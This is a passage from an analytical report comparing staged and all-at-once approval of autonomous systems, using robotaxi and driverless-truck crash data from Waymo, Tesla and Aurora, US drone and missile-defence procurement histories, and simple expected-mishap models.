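Road type is harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more on slow streets than people do, that explains some of the difference in severity. Waymo's adjustment for location should account for part of this. The human mileage is available only as annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher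 late at night.

The comparison's main limitation for an authority approving updates is that it combines every software version since 2020. Waymo says that splitting the miles would leave too few for reliable statistics. At its present scale, that is true mainly for rare outcomes. Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a new version would cover about 16 million in four weeks. Over that distance it would have about 11 injury crashes at the current rate and 60 at the human rate, a difference that evaluators would quickly notice. But a version ten times as likely as its predecessors to cause a serious injury would still have a 17 percent chance of completing those four weeks without causing one.

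Deaths are rarer still. A fleet with no fatalities would need to drive 275 million miles to show that its fatality rate is no higher than the national rate. Waymo has driven almost that far, but it does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison.

Hawkins (2026) reports a broader complaint from safety advocates that Waymo's data are incomplete. Crash statistics don't include a car that blocks an ambulance or drives past a stopped school bus, as some of Waymo's did, unless there is a collision. An authority should therefore count such events separately.

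### Tesla's wider start

Tesla started in many places, with a human driver in each car. In October 2020, it gave a small group of owners a system that steers through city streets but needs the driver's constant attention. By November 2022, anyone in North America who had paid for the system could use it. Tesla now calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 to invited riders, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. Within weeks, NHTSA was asking about videos of the cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Tesla began offering some rides without an employee aboard in January 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its ride service still had human drivers because California limits unsupervised vehicles,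 according to Jacobs' *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*.

By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* takes this estimate from the news site Electrek and compares it with Tesla's own figure of one minor crash every 229,000 miles for the average American driver. The robotaxis' crash rate is four times as high on these figures, but the comparison is unreliable because the 14 include a crash with a bus while the robotaxi was standing still, and human drivers may not report minor crashes at all.

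Waymo is a fairer comparison because it files the same reports. It averaged one crash every 98,000 miles, so 800,000 miles would have produced about eight. A fleet with Waymo's rate would have 14 or more crashes over that distance about 4 percent of the time. This is moderately strong evidence that Tesla's early service did worse, especially as Tesla had people aboard to prevent crashes. The gap may be wider than it looks, because companies had to report more minor contacts before June 2025, and much of Waymo's record dates from that period.

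In July 2026, Tesla said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if this means that nobody was hurt, the distance is too short to show much. Based on Waymo's estimate of the human injury rate in Austin, ordinary drivers would have a 29 percent chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

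Tesla's fleet was also small. Dagens put it at fewer than 50 cars in Austin early in 2026, when Waymo had more than 2,000 across several cities. In July, *事故最少、车却越来越少，特斯拉Robotaxi到底怎么了？* (吴, 2026) described a shrinking fleet that was not on the same scale as Waymo's. Tesla had reached Dallas by then, but a reporter there needed nearly two hours for a trip that usually takes 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

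Around September, Tesla opened a service with the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports that the Cybercabs had been in eight crashes by mid-November. Without the mileage, we can't tell whether that is a high rate. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argued that in the latest federal data, robotaxi crashes had grown faster than miles driven.

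Motorhead made the same argument about the supervised system in owners' cars. It counted 950 crashes in which airbags inflated between January and September 2026, well over twice the number a year earlier. City driving had grown from 36 to 42 percent of the system's miles in about a year. City streets are harder to drive than highways, so this shift could raise the crash rate even if the software had improved.

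### Aurora's trucks

Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. Less than three weeks later, it put an observer back in the driver's seat. Paccar, which builds the trucks, had asked for one because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora said the observer was not needed for safety and that its software would still do all the driving, including pulling over after a fault.

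The company then widened its operation mostly one condition at a time. It added night driving in the summer of 2025, a route from Fort Worth to El Paso that autumn, and rain, fog and strong wind early in 2026. By late October 2025, the trucks had driven about 100,000 miles without a human at the controls. Even with no crashes, that distance would only support a claim that the trucks crash at most about once every 33,000 miles. It is also only a fifth of the driverless distance that California now requires of heavy trucks.

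Putting the observer back did not mean that the software had failed. An approval covers a whole vehicle, and a parts supplier or manufacturer may have doubts that the software company does not share. But if observers could take the wheel, Aurora's later miles are evidence that the software can drive unaided only if the logs show that no observer needed to intervene.

### A few places without a driver, or many with one

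Waymo removed the human driver at an early stage and then expanded city by city. This order has produced much better evidence about driverless operation, because the crash and mileage records come from cars driving without a human. The gradual expansion also limited how many people a serious fault could endanger while the company was still learning.

A supervised system used in many places also meets more kinds of road and weather than a fleet in five cities, and its owners pay for the driving. Engineers can find situations in the records that they had not thought of. But the records cover only supervised driving, and owners are not trained test drivers.

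Years of supervised driving across North America did not allow Tesla to skip a narrow driverless stage. It opened its robotaxi service in one city, with employees aboard. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had predicted that the service would reach half of the US population by the end of 2025, but by then it operated only in Austin and, with human drivers, in the Bay Area. The supervised miles may have made the driverless stage safer or quicker, but Tesla has published too little to show this.

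These cases cannot prove that one order is safer. Waymo uses laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras, so the difference in results may come from the equipment. Starting in a few places did not prevent the fatal Uber crash in 2018 or keep Cruise from losing its permits in 2023. A company can also combine the two orders, using supervised driving over a wide area to find hazards and then measuring driverless performance in one small area at a time. The driverless record should count for much more than the supervised one in decisions to approve driverless service.

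### What the crash reports leave unknown

No US rule requires companies to report their mileage nationally, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. They counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that may have been serious enough to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023. Cruise's cars were likely or possibly the main contributor in 22 percent of these crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo's. The numbers are small, and without Cruise's mileage it is unclear which company crashed more often.

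Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files federal reports. This can show that intersection crashes make up an unusually small share of a fleet's crashes. But it can't show how often the fleet crashes, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

The reports are also inconsistent. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because the same crash could appear in several companies' reports or in several updates. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then changed this five months later to a minor injury with hospitalisation. It also withheld its crash descriptions as confidential until 2026. The published descriptions showed that remote operators had been driving the car in at least two crashes, one into a metal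 fence and one into a construction barricade. The federal data do not distinguish a remote operator who steers from one who only gives advice, although only the first replaces the machine as driver.

On 16 June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of much of the most minor crash damage. A fall in a company's reported crashes after that date may therefore be due to the rule change rather than safer driving.

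Teoh and colleagues recommended that companies report their miles every month, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also asked for one main record per crash and for injuries to be rated on the scale that police use. The California DMV now requires mileage data as well as collision reports, so regulators there should be able to calculate crash rates for companies that have never published them.

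## How staged fielding compares with approving the whole system at once

Nobody has released the same driverless car both in stages and all at once, so road data cannot show which procedure is better. The comparison therefore relies partly on how the two procedures work and partly on evidence from weapons programmes, whose costs and delays US government auditors have tracked for decades.

### Side by side

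| | All-at-once fielding | Staged fielding |
|---|---|---|
| First use | After the system has passed its tests for every task | After it has passed for one task |
| Full use | Soon after the single approval | After several reviews, or never |
| Cost | One large test programme, and expensive repairs if a fault appears later | A smaller first test, then recording, supervision and a review for every step |
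| Known at each decision | Test results for all tasks, but no record of real use | A field record for approved tasks, and perhaps shadow decisions for the next |
| Who bears the risk of harm | Very few people before approval, then everyone the system reaches | A few users and bystanders at first, then more with each step |

Suppose testers need two years to test the hypothetical fighter's reconnaissance and four more to test everything else. Approving the whole system at once gives commanders nothing for six years. Staged fielding gives them reconnaissance after two years, but if three later approvals each wait six months for field data and a review, commanders get the full capability only after seven and a half years. In GALCF, the first release also has to wait until developers have built the riskier capabilities.

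In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense draws a related contrast between traditional testing and testing that continues throughout a system's life. In traditional testing, early research, the vendor's tests, developmental tests and operational tests follow one another as separate stages, mainly to support major programme decisions. This sequence assumes that the system will not change once users have it. The department wants testing to continue because developers may update an autonomous system every week or even every day. Testers then have to report quickly while keeping their conclusions credible, and the department acknowledges that speed and quality conflict. If an update goes out before testers have good data, the end user bears the risk that it does not work.

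An authority could approve a whole system at once and still test it for the next thirty years, but in staged fielding the results also determine what the system may do next. Staged fielding also gives testers more influence. Miller (2025), an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, argues in the article *Then What?* that formal tests often come too late in development to change the design much.

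### Expected mishaps

Suppose an authority believes there is a 90 percent chance that a system is good, with 1 mishap per million missions, and a 10 percent chance that it is bad, with 1 mishap per 1,000 missions. Testing has not shown which it is.

If the authority approves everything and first reviews the record after 11,100 missions, a bad system will have had about 11.1 mishaps and a good one about 0.011. The expected number is:

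0.1 × 11.1 + 0.9 × 0.0111 ≈ 1.12

Under staged fielding, the authority instead allows 100 missions, then 1,000, then 10,000, and stops after any stage that had a mishap.

| Stage | Chance that a bad system gets this far | Expected mishaps in the stage | Chance that the system is bad if the record is still clean afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missions | 100% | 0.01 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 missions | 90% | 0.09 | 3.6% |
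| 10,000 missions | 33% | 0.34 | About 1 in 600,000 |

The total is about 0.44 mishaps, 60 percent fewer than with no review. More than three-quarters of these come from the last stage, because a tenfold jump is too large for the evidence behind it. One extra review after 3,000 of the last 10,000 missions would halve the total to 0.22. The first review is useful mainly for examining near misses and shadow decisions, since 100 clean missions hardly change the odds.

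So far, the calculation assumes that nobody acts on a mishap until the next review. Acting sooner makes a large difference.

| When the authority stops the system | Expected mishaps, all at once | Expected mishaps, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the first mishap | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3,000 missions after it, or at the end of the stage if that comes sooner | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Only at the end of the approved missions or stage | 1.12 | 0.44 |

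If the authority can ground every machine the moment one has a mishap, staged fielding prevents no mishaps, because a bad system has only one whether it is approved in stages or all at once. Stages help when the authority learns of a mishap late, because fewer missions take place in the meantime. California suspended Cruise 22 days after its car dragged a pedestrian. A fleet the size of Waymo's now drives more than 12 million miles in that time.

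In the model, every mission is the same task. In practice, staged fielding starts with less dangerous work, so early mishaps do less harm, but the early record also provides less evidence about the dangerous work that follows.

### Global Hawk and Predator

The best-known military comparison is between two drones, the Global Hawk and the Predator. Neither had the kind of autonomy that makes a system hard to test, so their histories are evidence about cost and delay rather than safety. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006) traces both to successful demonstration projects that began in 1994.

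In 2001, the Air Force planned to buy Global Hawks much like the demonstrators and to add better sensors once they were shown to work. A year later, it decided on a larger aircraft, the Global Hawk B, and set out to develop the sensors and to design, test and build the aircraft all at the same time. GAO calls this overlap "concurrency".

The Predator's managers followed the incremental approach more closely. The first version was a reconnaissance aircraft, and the Air Force later added missiles, the same order of tasks as for the hypothetical fighter. The Air Force first planned to develop the larger Predator B in much the same way as the Global Hawk B, but senior leaders instead made it a separate programme with its own decision points and deferred further increments until requirements and resources matched.

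| | Global Hawk, March 2001 to January 2006 | Predator B, February 2004 to January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $925 million, rising to $2,459 million | $154 million, rising to $178 million |
| Planned aircraft | 63, falling to 51 | 63 throughout |
| Total programme cost per aircraft | $75.6 million, rising 73% to $130.5 million | $17.3 million, rising 11% to $19.2 million |

Production of the Global Hawk B began in July 2004. Within a year, the programme had authorised more than 2,000 changes to a set of 1,400 engineering drawings, and the company that made the tail had scrapped seven of its first eight main structural parts. Operational testing of the new design slipped by two years. A design change can cost ten times as much once production has started. In 2007, the programme had to adopt a new baseline after a critical breach of the legal limits on cost growth (IDA, 2011).

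These figures suggest that small steps work better, but the comparison is rough. They cover almost five years for the Global Hawk and only two for the Predator B, which was a cheaper aircraft with mostly mature technology. The Predator B plan also had some overlap between buying and testing. Its managers planned to buy 21 aircraft before initial operational testing ended and to modify about ten of them afterwards. Their more cautious revised plan also delayed the aircraft's first operational capability by three years.

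The Air Force was building Global Hawks before it had resolved the largest risks. GAO described this plan as "spiral development" and the Predator's as "incremental", but building before resolving the largest risks is almost the opposite of what Boehm proposed, so the spiral approach may not be at fault.

### Missile defence

In 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Missile Defense Agency to deploy a first set of defences by 2004. The agency planned to develop them in stages, which it called "spirals" or "blocks". GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003) supported this approach in principle, noting that programmes do best when they improve products over time instead of attempting big leaps.

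The agency met the deadline for its ground-based interceptors, which are meant to destroy long-range missiles above the atmosphere. It did so by developing, testing, building and fielding them at the same time, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012). The first interceptor arrived in 2004, but none hit a target in a test until 2006. By then the agency had committed to an improved version. It received 12 of these before halting deliveries in 2011. Both flight tests of the new version failed.

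The cost of flight tests to confirm that the improved version worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. Repairing the ten interceptors that remained after the tests would cost roughly $180 million more. Commanders had expected the improved version in fiscal year 2009, but would not know until at least 2013 whether they could declare it operational.

The agency kept fielding in steps after the evidence for each step had fallen behind. In 2009, GAO reported that the agency was delivering equipment close to schedule but running fewer tests than planned. In most cases, it had also reduced the evidence it intended to require before declaring a capability operational. The main failure was the lack of testing between steps. This was not staged fielding as defined here, because the next step did not depend on results from the last.

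But that defence of staged fielding can go too far. If supporters dismissed every failed programme as not truly staged, no evidence could count against the method. Early fielding also helped cause the missing tests. GAO found that buying weapons before testing them creates pressure to keep producing them even after tests reveal problems. The Missile Defense Agency twice bought more of an older ship-based interceptor because its replacement was late, partly to prevent a break in production. Supporters of staged fielding should expect this pressure and count it among the method's drawbacks.

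Missile defence is also badly suited to learning from use. A reconnaissance drone produces data on every flight, and the Global Hawk demonstrators and early aircraft flew more than 8,000 hours, over half of them in combat. These deployments took time and money from the programme, but officials considered them a valuable, realistic test. Keeping an interceptor in a silo can reveal maintenance problems, but it provides no evidence that the interceptor can hit a warhead. That evidence has to come from tests, however gradually the agency adds interceptors.

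### Faster buying and fewer testers

GAO's more recent work supports development in repeated cycles. GAO studied 14 leading companies and found that they release a "minimum viable product", the first version with enough capability for customers to value it, and then improve it using customer feedback. This evidence is limited because GAO chose the companies partly for their success, and others may have used the same methods and failed.

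The Pentagon has had trouble copying these companies. Its major programmes took about 10 years on average to deliver a capability in 2019 and now take more than 12, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). A faster route called the middle tier of acquisition is meant to produce a prototype or a fielded weapon within five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, the same mistake as in the Global Hawk B. Some officials told GAO (2024) that repeated cycles did not apply to their programme or were not feasible for it.

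In November 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered changes to get weapons to troops faster. His memorandum called for better test infrastructure and more adaptable testing, but also for less oversight of tests, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). GAO had already found that the test policies for the two routes with most of the spending, one of them the middle tier, largely omitted testing in repeated cycles.

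Hegseth had cut posts at the main oversight office for operational testing six months earlier. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports a reduction from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts before the cut, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. In February 2026, it included only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts.

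GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes the auditors' concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The military services also test their own weapons, so testing continues despite the cuts. But staged fielding depends more on independent reviewers than all-at-once fielding does. An office with enough people to examine a programme once may not have enough to examine it four times. If the programme widens on schedule without those reviews, it repeats the mistake made in missile defence.

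The Air Force is buying its new Collaborative Combat Aircraft in increments. These semi-autonomous combat drones will fly alongside crewed fighters. The two designs in the first increment first flew in August and October 2025, according to TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*. The Air Force Test Center announced tests to integrate their weapons in February 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the service ordered both into production on 17 June, with at least 150 aircraft due by the end of the decade.

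Separate contracts cover the software that will fly their missions. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes a pool of six vendors, three of which are competing in the first of two six-month phases. The service plans to choose a main provider by summer 2027. All six vendors must follow a government-owned design standard so that their software can run on different aircraft.

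This separation would suit staged fielding, because an authority could restrict or replace the software without scrapping the aircraft. Still, the service has ordered aircraft about a year before it expects to choose their main software. That is less risky than the overlap in the Global Hawk B, because both prototypes had already flown and software is easier to replace than a wing. But an "increment" is a batch of aircraft to build and does not determine which decisions the software may make. If the service changes vendors, it will also need new evidence.

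### Exposing the public to field learning

Staged fielding tests whether a machine is safe by exposing people to it, so it resembles a medical experiment done without the patients' consent. Unlike a patient who is offered a trainee surgeon, a pedestrian cannot refuse to share the road with a test car. The woman killed by Uber's car in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a trial.

Staged fielding exposes bystanders to a machine of uncertain safety without their consent, and approving the whole system at once does the same to more people. This difference favors staging only if the authority would otherwise have approved the whole system. When a machine can't be fully tested, a careful authority without the staged option would approve nothing, so it is fairer to compare the risks of staged fielding with those people already face.

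Suppose people now fly the missions in the earlier example and have 1 mishap per 10,000 missions, or 1.11 over 11,100 missions. With staged fielding, and people taking over whenever the authority stops the machine, the expected number of mishaps falls to about 0.51, so bystanders as a group would be safer even during the trial. But if people have only 1 mishap per 100,000 missions, the trial raises the expected number from 0.11 to 0.45. The machine would then have to fly about 42,000 more missions to prevent as many mishaps as the trial added, and the bystanders it protected might not be the same people the trial endangered.

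Later success does not remove this objection. Waymo's low crash rate is a strong reason to let its cars keep driving, but nobody knew that rate when the first driverless cars appeared in Phoenix.

Learner drivers are a partial precedent for staged fielding. Societies let them practise on public roads without asking pedestrians for consent, as long as someone experienced sits beside them. But most adults were once learners, so the burden and the benefit fall on much the same people, whereas a company's trial may burden one neighbourhood while the profits go elsewhere. A software fault can also affect a whole fleet, rather than just the one car a learner is driving.

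An authority cannot get consent from every passer-by, but it can require that a trial not increase bystanders' expected risk. It can also announce where and when the machines will operate, give local representatives the power to pause them, and guarantee compensation without requiring injured people to prove fault. If a trial would raise the risk for later benefits, elected officials should decide openly whether to allow it, since the developer has too much to gain. Civilians near a foreign battlefield usually have no representative to consult, which is a strong reason to collect as much early military data as possible on test ranges.

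### Commitment, usefulness and combinations

Experience with missile defence supports the objection that early use makes a programme hard to stop. But a programme that fields the whole system at once also becomes hard to stop, even before anyone has used the system. After 12 years of work and billions of dollars in spending, the official who must accept or reject the whole weapon is under great pressure to accept it.

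Under staged fielding, the authority can limit this pressure by buying only as many machines as the current stage needs. In 2006, GAO similarly advised the Air Force to limit Global Hawk production until tests had demonstrated an integrated system. The Department of Defense refused, arguing that a limit would cause significant costs and delays and that the department was already managing the risk. The limit should therefore be in the contract from the beginning, when suppliers can still plan for it.

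Another objection is that part of a system may be useless on its own. Miller describes an experimental rifle scope that solved specific problems for US Marines but was ruled out because it ran on batteries, and riflemen would have had to carry spares to use their rifles. More field data would not have helped, because the problem was in the basic design. Part of a system can also be useful but not worth its price. If the fighter is approved only for reconnaissance for five years, a cheap drone might do the same work. The Predator shows that a first task can be valuable by itself, but planners have to establish this for each system before they divide it.

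Approving the whole system at once has an advantage when tasks that are safe separately become dangerous together, because testers can test the complete system. With the Global Hawk, the risk was a physical conflict between parts. The Air Force was building aircraft before the advanced sensors were ready, and GAO warned that the aircraft might not have enough space, power or cooling for them.

However, testers in an all-at-once programme cannot try every combination of tasks either, and its single approval permits the combinations they missed. In GALCF, testers can examine the complete system on a range before the first release, and the authority can then approve the tasks one at a time. This combines much of the benefit of whole-system testing with the smaller exposure of staged fielding, but the programme must pay for both.

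### When one full approval is better

Staged fielding is unnecessary when failures do little damage or a simulator has proved accurate. In those cases, it would delay useful work and add reviews without revealing much about the system.

Other systems produce too little evidence in use. An emergency shutdown system at a nuclear plant may never have to act, and a probe to another planet flies only once. Developers can also learn little safely from use if the first mishap could be a catastrophe. In these cases, the evidence has to come from tests, analysis and a simple design.

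A capability may need a single approval if it cannot be divided into tasks and is useful only at full scale. For example, a collision-avoidance system that works only when every aircraft in a region carries it cannot start with five aircraft.

A single approval can also be the better choice if the authority lacks the staff or data to review a system between stages, or the power to stop it. The reviews would then be a formality, and users might trust them too much. One thorough test by independent experts would provide better protection. That test must be stricter than the test for a low-risk first task, because nobody will check the system again before it does its most dangerous work.
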